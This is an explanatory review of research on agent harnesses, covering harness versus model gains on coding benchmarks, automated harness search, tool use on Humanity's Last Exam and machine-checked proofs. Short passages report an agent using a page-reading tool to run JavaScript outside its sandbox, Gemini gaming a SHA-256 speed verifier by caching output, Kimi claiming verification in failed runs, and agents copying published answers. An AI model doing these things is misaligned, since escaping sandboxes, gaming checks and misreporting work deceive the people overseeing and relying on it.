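| mini-SWE-agent | 52.80% | 64.93% | 67.60% |
| SWE-agent | +9.60 | +4.07 | |
| OpenHands | +13.60 | +5.47 | |
| An entry labelled "Tools" | +10.40 | +7.47 | +5.60 |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a better model leaves fewer tasks for the harness to fix. But OpenHands' advantage also fell as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, from 29% to 16%. The remaining tasks are presumably harder, however, and the figures come from leaderboard entries, whose settings may differ.

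Hu and colleagues then ran mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair. OpenCode led by about 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest of five Qwen models and by 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. This is weak evidence because each pairing of model and harness was run only once. If reruns change 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, chance alone would shift the lead by ten tasks or more about a quarter of the time. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made the harness matter more.

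### Too weak to use it, too strong to need it

The pattern was different for five DeepSeek models. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middling V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to V4-Pro, the strongest (34.3% against 33.7%, a difference of two tasks). Hu and colleagues suggest that a model below some threshold of ability can't use a complex harness, while a model well above it can solve familiar tasks with a simple one.

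The logs fit this account. R1 took about 9 steps per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it barely used what the harness offered. V3 went from 16 steps in mini-SWE-agent to 36 in OpenCode. V4-Pro took half as many steps in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent but made more tool calls per step.

A model can be too small to benefit from an elaborate harness. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on spreadsheet work, simulated phone apps and chemistry. Its average success rate was 23.3% with only a command line and 15.9% in Claude Code. The paper attributes the drop to Claude Code's long instructions and large set of general tools, which a model of this size handles poorly.

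But the same model reached 41.7% in harnesses that an automatic process had fitted to each kind of task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.4-mini, in a harness written by a stronger model, beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks. These harnesses moved some of the reasoning into ordinary program code. The threshold therefore applies much less to harnesses that make choices for a model than to those that give it more choices.

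### Harder and less familiar work

On ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a whole program, the trend was the opposite. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, a set of 54 open-ended tasks built around existing software projects, the gains similarly started with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. On the full ProgramBench set, OpenCode added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max, compared with 2.67 on SWE-bench Pro.

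A repair usually changes a few functions in a few files, whereas rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines. Hu and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained their models specifically on repair tasks. If so, the shrinking gains on SWE-bench partly reflect training on one kind of task.

Ye and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B, support this reading. The fitted harnesses raised its score by 1 point on spreadsheets and lowered it by 1.8 points on phone apps, both well within the noise. In chemistry, where the task was to work out which ingredients would produce a given molecule, the harness raised the score from 50% to 66%. That harness contained rules about reactions and code to check that a proposed molecule was valid.

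*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also found the largest gain for the strongest of three models. On the hardest simulated household chores, a richer harness raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 17% to 61%, while two small Qwen models stayed at zero in most set-ups. However, the richer harness listed the tools that would work at each moment, so it supplied facts as well as organisation. Starace's finding that Claude Opus gained most on the harder GAIA questions is consistent with this, but differences in the tools complicate the comparison.

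### From technique to training

A gain from a harness can also disappear when the developer trains the technique into the next model, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that such training mostly amplifies behaviour the pretrained model already has. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand maths problems helped more than training models to imitate millions of worked solutions.

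Newer experiments try to train whole harnesses into the model. Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review every step Qwen3.5-9B proposed, using the fitted harness as a private guide, and correct the steps that departed from it. They then fine-tuned the small model on the corrected runs and removed the reviewer and the harness. The average success rate rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% the model achieved with the harness before fine-tuning.

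The stronger reviewer alone does not explain this. On the chemistry tasks, the small model scored 12% before training, 11% after training on reviews made without the harness as a guide, and 30% after training on reviews made with it. Training the model to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's runs left its score at 12%. The model learned procedures, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it, better than specialist knowledge. In chemistry, the untrained model with its harness still did better, at 38%.

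Some of the improvement that looks like a model absorbing its harness comes just from practice on the task. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) used a harness in which Qwen3-8B drafts an answer, looks up similar labelled cases and reconsiders. On classifying chemical reactions, the model scored 30% alone and 79% in the harness. After training on the harness's guidance, it scored 91% without the harness and 84% with it. But ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task, with no harness, reached 90%. On predicting criminal charges, the harness-based training had a clearer advantage, scoring 69.5 against 62.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

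*SkillScaffold* (2026) supplied written skills during reinforcement learning and later switched them off. Success without the skills rose by 17 to 65 points across four benchmarks, but the same caution applies because these gains were measured on tasks that had been part of the training.

### Training inside one harness

Developers also train models in the harness that customers will use, which can make the models more dependent on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Polar* how much a small model gains from such training. Their software sits between an unmodified harness and the model, records every call, and turns the calls into training data. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B in each of four harnesses on 293 repair tasks, then tested each copy in its own harness on SWE-bench Verified.

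| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

The model could already repair software, as its scores elsewhere show, but it did not know Codex's tools or how to submit a fix in Codex. Most of the 22.6-point gain probably came from learning those conventions. The model had little left to learn in Qwen Code, its native harness, where its score changed by only 0.6 points, or three tasks. Training cut the gap between the best and worst harness from 31 points to 14, so the choice of harness still mattered afterwards.

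How much a harness helps also depends on when it is added. Kim and colleagues trained small models on the household chores with harnesses of varying detail. A model trained in the plainest harness and then given the richest one scored up to 22.5 points lower than a model trained in the richest harness throughout. A short second round of training closed part of the gap. Someone who upgrades the harness of a finished model may therefore gain much less than a developer who trains the model in the better harness, at least with models this small.

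Narrow training can also make a model perform worse than it did before training when the tools change. Kim and colleagues merged 13 tools into 5 with new names but the same functions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the plainest harness succeeded on 2.7% of tasks with the new tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model before that training. The trained model kept calling tools that did not exist. Models trained with detailed tool descriptions did much better.

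Training across varied harnesses seems to reduce the problem. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into five parts with three versions of each, giving 243 combinations, and trains a small Qwen model on 18 of them. Across three benchmarks and a mixture of unfamiliar harnesses, the model averaged 39.0%, compared with 29.8% after training in a single harness. On one set of professional tasks in Claude Code, which neither training run included, single-harness training lowered the score from 6.8% to 5.8%, while varied training raised it to 14.8%. But Ye and colleagues cite a coding study in which training across harnesses did not improve performance in a new, minimal harness.

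### What stays outside the model

Zhao and colleagues expect training to replace the reasoning habits that a harness supplies, but not the live access to tools. Ye and colleagues report that their method could not fully capture context management.

A model can also do only a limited amount of searching on its own. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) treats a problem as a route through a graph, where the points are states of the reasoning and the links are valid steps. With a harness, the model only has to check whether one point links to another. The harness keeps a list of visited points and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of links. Without the harness, the model has to find the whole route itself, using the same number of layers however large the graph is.

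If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory (NL ⊄ TC⁰) is true, no network of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve every such problem in one pass. A chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

An experiment on competition maths was consistent with the theory. Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6% of the problems in a harness that called it 85 times and combined its solutions. The same model, trained on records of those runs, levelled off near 36% in a single attempt. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In a separate test on arithmetic, a longer chain of thought also closed the gap. A developer can therefore train a model to do the harness's search itself, but may need a larger model or more tokens.

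Other jobs could move in either direction. In the Nanyang comparison, Li and colleagues found that a harness prompt telling the model Kimi K3 to re-check every requirement before finishing appeared in 54 of 63 Terminal-Bench runs, but did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs they read closely. In 35 of its 45 failures, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified everything. Li and colleagues suggest training models to choose better checks and leaving simple safeguards, such as time limits on commands, to the harness.

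### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using more computation keep overtaking those systems. A hand-written workflow for an agent is human knowledge of this kind, so on this view the next model will make it useless. Ye and colleagues similarly observe that harness code relies on assumptions about a model's behavior, which become outdated when the model changes.

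The same idea led to mini-SWE-agent. Its developers had built SWE-agent in 2024, with special tools for viewing and editing files, and a year later they judged that better models no longer needed most of SWE-agent. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard largely supports their judgment. On ProgramBench, though, Hu and colleagues gained about four points by adding file tools to mini-SWE-agent.

Sutton's argument applies best to the parts of a harness that give fixed instructions about how to do a job. It does not count against letting a model test its work and try again. That is a form of search, and the essay names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

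Defenders of harness engineering reply that each new model opens up tasks that need new harnesses. Nobody needed compaction or subagents when models only answered questions. The ProgramBench results and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) support this reply. The paper found that ready-made procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had the information and tools to devise them itself. The gains came with higher token use, and the experiment could not separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra thinking.

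### Counting the gain once

Because of absorption, a forecaster who adds harness gains to model gains can overestimate the total. On the leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands solved 66.4% of the tasks, slightly more than Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, solved in mini-SWE-agent. Changing the harness therefore helped about as much as moving to the next model release. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent, changing only the harness added 13.6 points and changing only the model added 12.1, but changing both added 17.6, less than the 25.7-point sum of the separate gains.

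When a developer trains a technique into a model, users keep the benefit, but it is counted as model progress. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.7 came from post-training. A trend line through the scores of successive models already includes such gains.

Harnesses can also contribute to progress that is credited to models, because they help produce the next model's training data. To make training examples, Xu and colleagues ran a larger Qwen model in the Pi harness on 1,638 repair tasks and kept the 504 runs that passed every test. Some progress that forecasters attribute to compute or better algorithms may therefore depend on earlier harness work.

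If all training stopped, any technique still in the harness would have to stay there, and users would pay for it on every run. Ye and colleagues trained the behaviour into a small model's weights, which cut input tokens by 27% to 87%, depending on the task.

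## Letting AI systems search for better harnesses

Engineers usually improve a harness by reading failed runs and trying a few changes. If existing models have a lot of unused capability, a program that tries many more changes should find some of it without altering the weights. Several groups built such programs in 2025 and 2026. Their results are also evidence of how much unused capability there is, because when a search stops finding improvements, there may be none left to find.

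### The search loop

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the work to a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The system first runs a few existing harnesses on a set of tasks and stores their code, scores and full run records in a folder. It then repeats four steps:

1. The agent looks through the folder with ordinary search commands to work out why earlier harnesses failed.
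2. It writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python program.
3. The system discards any that do not run and tests the rest on the same tasks.
4. It adds their code, scores and records to the folder.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Its objective is

H* = arg max over H of E[r(τ, x)], with x ∼ X and τ ∼ p_M(H, x).

Here M is the fixed model, H a harness, x a task from the distribution X, τ the record of one run and r its score. The best harness, H*, has the highest average score over all tasks in X. A real search can only average over the tasks it has, so it may pick a harness that does well on those tasks but not on others.

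The agent found much better harnesses when it could read the run records. On text classification, its best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks when it could read the records, compared with 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and written summaries.

| Test | Simple baseline | Best hand-built rival | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 27.4% (no examples) | 40.9% (ACE, which builds up notes) | 48.6% |
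| Olympiad-level maths, average of five models | 34.1% (no worked solutions) | 38.1% (standard retrieval of solutions) | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% (Terminus-2) | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.3% (Terminus-2) | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% |

Most of the lead in classification came from one dataset, on criminal charges, where accuracy was 45% compared with 29% for ACE. In maths, the harness looks up similar problems in a library of more than 500,000 solved ones, but a standard lookup method helped nearly as much.

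The Terminal-Bench result is the weakest. The search began with Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built harness that scored 74.7% with Opus, and added 1.7 points, or fewer than two of the 89 tasks. A gain this small could come from rerunning the same harness. The search also used the same tasks as the final score, though Lee and colleagues checked the new code for task-specific text. They could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code.

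### Agents that rewrite themselves

Reported gains were much larger for earlier systems, which started from much lower scores. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent edited its own code, and its success rate on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of every version of itself that can still edit code. Each round, it picks a version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version then reads its own test logs and rewrites part of itself. Keeping weaker versions lets the search return to designs that lead to improvements only later. The first version had only a command line and a file editor. Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming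 languages. The hand-built OpenHands scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the search roughly matched existing engineering.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists two systems that started with higher scores. HarnessFix, which diagnoses failed runs and repairs the harness, rose from 45.3% to 57.3%. Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works, rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. The gains equalled 43% of the tasks failed at the start for the self-improving coding agent, 38% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 22% for HarnessFix and 16% for Live-SWE-agent. The models and task samples differ, but a weak initial harness seems to leave much more room for improvement.

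When a strong agent writes a harness for a weaker model, as in Meta-Harness's classification test, part of the gain may be the stronger model's skill. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that help by having one fixed model do the tasks and edit its own harness. After each batch of runs, the system groups failures that share a cause, such as a missing output file. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. The system tests every edit on two sets of tasks, one whose run records the model can see and one whose records stay hidden. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of passes on the visible and hidden sets, the system accepts an edit only when

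Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0.

It merges the accepted edits and starts again. The table gives pass rates on the hidden tasks before and after the search. AppWorld is a simulation of everyday apps.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
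| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

These test scores are biased upward because the acceptance rule also used the hidden tasks, so it tended to keep lucky results. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench was one extra success in 66 attempts. Its gain on AppWorld, from 74 to 140 successes in 180 attempts, is far too large to be luck.

The edits were ordinary. MiniMax's new harness included instructions to create the required output file early and to stop and reassess after 50 tool calls. On one task, Qwen had written a required script, run into editing errors, deleted the script and stopped. Its new harness included an instruction to recreate any missing file after a tool error.

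The starting harness was also very basic. With it, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved only 19.5% of the SWE-bench sample, counting visible and hidden tasks together. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B solved about 34% of the full benchmark in Pi and Qwen Code before any extra training. Much of the larger model's rise to 41.5% may therefore have come from fixing a weak starting harness.

### New tasks and other models

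Some of what a search finds carries over to new tasks and models. On nine classification datasets that Meta-Harness had not searched, its harness scored 73.1% and ACE scored 70.2%, a lead of 2.9 points, down from the original 7.7. Compared with no retrieval, the maths harness added about 5 points on average to the scores of four models that had not been used to choose it.

Carrying the gains over to a different benchmark is harder. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Meta-Harness and three other search methods from the same starting harnesses with Claude Opus 4.8. All four did well on the tasks used for the search, but they kept little of the gain on other benchmarks of office-type work, and several scored below the starting harness.

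RRSI, the researchers' own method, restrains the search by allowing fewer changes per round as it goes on, rejecting edits that mention particular tasks, and requiring a larger gain from a harness that costs more to run. It raised scores by 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark used in the search, and by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search did not use. The resulting harness used 30% fewer tokens than one from an unrestrained search. Xia and colleagues had an interest in promoting RRSI over other methods, but the small gain on SWE-bench Verified is their own best result there.

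Searches seem to do better on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for GPT-5 mini on tasks that the search never used. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 45.3% with the initial harness, 54.7% with one from Meta-Harness and 60.0% with one from the paper's own method. On Terminal-Bench, the scores were 17.6%, 23.5% and 29.4%. The paper's method links each observation to a proposed explanation, the change that tests it and the result, so later changes can build on earlier findings.

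Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, tested whether a harness developed with one model also helped another, and measured how many tokens it used. On 40 unseen repair tasks, a search that changed one part of the harness at a time raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 5% to 40%. The same harness, with no further search, raised the stronger Gemini 4 Argon's score from 10% to 37.5%. An unrestricted rewrite of the harness did slightly better with Flash (42.5%) but worse with Argon (30%), and it used nearly ten times as many tokens with Flash.

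The restrained search took 100 trial runs. The harness it produced used 47,000 tokens per task, compared with 115,000 for the original, and Shah and Kathrotia calculate that this saving made up for the trial runs in fewer than 100 tasks. However, the original was easy to improve on because it stopped after 12 turns, and in most runs the model used those turns to reread long files. Even the improved harness was probably poor, since an older Gemini model did far better on similar tasks in mini-SWE-agent.

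### Spending the compute on more attempts

Every round of a search runs the model on the tasks again, so a fair test has to compare the search with the same number of runs without it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using a search method called AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They tested three models, with five runs per task for each method. The table shows the average across models.

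| Method | No tests available: final answer correct | Tests available: at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the starting harness | 68.2% | |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Search for one shared harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

When no tests were available, the model chose the best of its five separate attempts, and this still beat the search. Wang and colleagues also report a wider gap, 82.0% to 69.7%, when tests were available. That comparison is unfair to the search, because the benchmark's tests pick the best of the five separate attempts, while the search gets a single attempt in its final harness.

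Repeated attempts also cost five times as much on every new task, whereas a better harness costs little or nothing extra once found, so the search could still be worthwhile if its harness worked on new tasks. Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. A test on 34 tasks could miss a real gain of several points, and the search ran for only five rounds, compared with Meta-Harness's 20. Even so, this is direct evidence that a search can raise scores on the tasks it uses without producing a better harness.

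The search did much better on long games. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar visual games without giving them the rules, and scores how efficiently they play compared with people. When Claude Opus 4.8 could rewrite its harness during a game, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Part of the gain came from better notes, and the rest came from skills and tools that the models wrote for themselves, such as one that compares successive frames. The agents had the same budget as an agent that kept its harness and revised its play.

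Games provide constant feedback, and a bare command line helps little with them. But each of these harnesses served a single game, so the result shows a model adapting to one task and provides little evidence of a reusable improvement.

### Where the search levels off

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the harness around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, until progress stalled. Claude then began training the model's weights on the task.

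| Task | Start | Best from harness changes | After weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning gene-activity data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Harness changes produced about 80% of the total gain on the gene data, 64% on the legal cases and 1% on the chip program. The legal figure after training is unreliable because the training runs were scored on the test cases.

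The middle column can overstate or understate the model's untapped capability. On the legal task, the harness came to rely on a conventional text classifier trained on labelled cases, so much of the 50% comes from the classifier and from Claude, which built it, rather than from a hidden ability of gpt-oss-120b. On the gene data, the trained model improved by adding two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers no lower than zero. A harness could have included the same two lines, so the search stalled while there were still useful changes to find.

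In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) found that the largest gain usually came in the first round of search. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best harness raised progress on the survival game Crafter from 11.6% to 44.6%. Scores in that search peaked in the fourth round and fell in the fifth and last. On NetHack, a very hard dungeon game, progress rose from zero to 0.2%. Zhou attributes this to both the model's limited ability and the lack of feedback, since an agent that never makes progress gives the search no information for improving the harness.

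The plateau also depends on the search method. GPT-5 mini reached 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified with Meta-Harness and 60.0% with a later method, so the first figure was not its limit. For someone who already has a good harness, the more useful number is how much a search adds to it. In coding, that has been a few points (1.7 over Terminus-KIRA, 4.8 for Live-SWE-agent), which suggests that engineers had already found most of the improvements that current searches can find. Searches may add more on work for which few people have built harnesses.

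## Research agents with and without search and code execution

Searches over harness code start from a model that can already run commands, so measuring how much the tools add requires testing the same model on the same questions with the tools switched off. On most agent benchmarks, a model without tools would score close to zero. But it can attempt academic questions from memory, so developers often publish scores on them with and without tools. With tools, the agent can search the web, read pages and run code before it answers. Products called deep research agents do this over many pages and return a report with citations.

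### Humanity's Last Exam

The usual test is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Subject experts wrote them to be hard even for specialists and hard to answer with a quick web search. The first three rows of the table come from R&D World (2026), a trade magazine that collected developers' figures, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has the tighter safeguards. The last column gives the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model missed without them.

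| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

With 2,500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so even the smallest gain is probably real. But the gains are modest for a change from no tools to a full set. They are also net of questions the model got wrong because it had tools, since Shi and colleagues found that a search can displace a correct answer the model already had.

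The gain from tools shrinks as the models improve, even as a share of the questions they missed without them. Newer models may remember or work out what older ones had to look up, or the shrinking gain may reflect stricter test limits. According to notes on *Humanity's Last Exam* published on GitHub, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, with its context compacted. Anthropic capped Fable 5.1 at 1 million tokens without compaction. The last four scores with tools also lie within 1.4 points of each other, which may mean that few of the remaining questions are answerable with these tools, or that some of the official answers are wrong.

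The choice of model can matter more than access to tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 57.2% with tools, which is lower than Fable 5.1's score without tools, though each company ran its own test.

### When the search finds the answer itself

People discuss the exam's questions online, so an agent with web access may find the answer instead of working it out. Copying from a page that reprints the question is not research in the way that looking up a melting point in a chemistry paper is. Liu and Han saw the same problem in coding, where the model fetched the published fix in most DeepSeek and Qwen attempts with web access.

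Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the agent opens a page. Claude Opus 5 then reviews every transcript, and Anthropic marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from such a source. The blocklist cannot cover pages that nobody has noticed, so some copied answers may still be marked correct. An agent also loses credit for a copied answer even if it could have solved the question alone. The true gain from research without copying could therefore be somewhat smaller or larger than the table shows.

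Anthropic also restricted the agent to opening addresses that had appeared in its search results or on pages it had read. In earlier testing, a model that could open any address was able to use a tool meant for reading pages to pass its own JavaScript to public web services, which ran the code outside the sandbox. A comparison of agents with and without a given tool can therefore include abilities that the testers didn't intend to provide.

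### Facts, calculation and checks

Search gives a model facts that it doesn't know or remembers badly. Code execution lets it calculate exactly, for example when a question requires a large sum or a count over thousands of cases. The model can also use code to check an answer, by substituting a proposed solution back into an equation or running a program against its tests. The exam's with-tools setting enables both search and code execution, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributes.

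BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, depends almost entirely on search. Developers report scores with search switched on, and the best are now above 90%. Comparing one agent with several is more useful. In R&D World's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% with one agent and 88.5% with several, while Mythos 5 rose from 88.0% to 93.3%. Several Opus 4.8 agents therefore did about as well as one agent using the stronger Mythos 5. Several agents can read more pages than one, so extra spending probably accounts for part of the gain.

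Tools add little in mathematics when the model can reason through most of the work. ArXivMath takes problems with a definite final answer from the abstracts of new research papers. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 four times on each of 49 problems, and it scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. The difference is five correct answers out of 196, which could easily be chance. The spread between models was much wider, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scoring 66.0% without tools.

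Training data may also have contaminated these scores. The problems come from abstracts posted in June 2026, and the model's training data runs to the same month. Anthropic did not verify whether the two overlap. If they do, the model may have seen some of the answers in training, which would raise its no-tools score and make tools look less useful than they are.

### Proposing, running and scoring

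Tools help more when the agent can use them repeatedly and see after each attempt whether it is making progress. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes changes to a program, the harness runs and scores each new version, and good versions become starting points for further changes.

Li and colleagues recorded what happens inside a similar loop in their study of AI research tasks. Each of the 36 tasks starts with a program that works but performs poorly, an objective, a time limit and an automatic verifier. The verifier gives a score between 0 and 1, set relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. The agent then repeats four steps:

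1. It chooses a change, such as a different algorithm or a faster way to store data.
2. It edits the program and gets the new version to run.
3. It saves the version, and the verifier scores it.
4. It keeps the change, repairs it or goes back to an earlier version.

In one task, an agent kept refining a Python program, but its score stayed near 0.37. After every five saved versions, the harness prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled. The agent then rewrote the program in C, which usually runs much faster, and the score rose to about 0.68.

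The records roughly show how much the loop adds to a model's first idea. Claude Opus 4.7's first scored version averaged 53% of the best score it achieved in the run, so nearly half came from later rounds. GPT-5.5 started at 45% of its eventual best and improved steadily over about ten scored versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 84% but scored only two or three versions per run. GPT-5.5 and Gemini ended with almost the same average result (0.663 and 0.652).

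Agents benefit from the history of their earlier attempts, not just from the program those attempts produced. Li and colleagues restarted agents halfway through their runs with the current program but without their context, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version scored lower than when the agent kept its history, by 0.04 to 0.15 on average. In the runs the researchers read closely, agents with a history avoided approaches that had already failed and reused settings that had worked, though a few held on to a wrong conclusion from earlier in the run.

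The loop improves whatever the verifier measures, which may not be what the researchers want. When asked to speed up SHA-256, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, Gemini 3.1 Pro stored the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the function was no faster.

Good scores also rarely required new ideas. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three for each pairing of model and task, and judged only three to be new approaches. Agents mostly combined known techniques, which is still useful to a company that wants faster software but is weaker evidence that such a loop would produce scientific discoveries.

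### What a verifier makes possible

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts is correct is above 99.99%. Without a verifier, choosing one answer at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a vote would usually pick a common mistake.

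The verifier also has to be very accurate. If it accepts a fraction f of the wrong answers and all of the right ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p at 0.1% and f at 1%, only 9% of accepted answers are right. A checker with a 1% error rate would be good enough for many purposes, but is of little use when correct answers are this rare.

Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model lacks an idea that the proof needs, the chance that any attempt succeeds may be effectively zero, and more attempts will not help. A verifier is therefore useful only when the model can produce a correct proof at least occasionally.

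### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics has a nearly perfect verifier in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Cole (2026) reports in *OpenAI Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. The search alone took about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

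The harness made it practical to spend that much effort on one problem, and Lean made it possible to trust the result. But the model was also new. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the unreleased model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. The result therefore doesn't show that models already on sale could have done the same with a better harness.

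Human work may have contributed too. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). If the agents did start from a promising human idea, less of the result is due to the model and the harness.

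In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude found the proof, with Alpöge guiding the approach for much of the way (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean version ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read nonstop at a line per second. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

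Lean had been available for years before either proof, so the verifier alone was not enough. A model has to write valid Lean before the verifier can help it, and recent models are much better at this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into formal language in 30 hours. A model below some level of ability cannot use the tool, as with complex harnesses in general.

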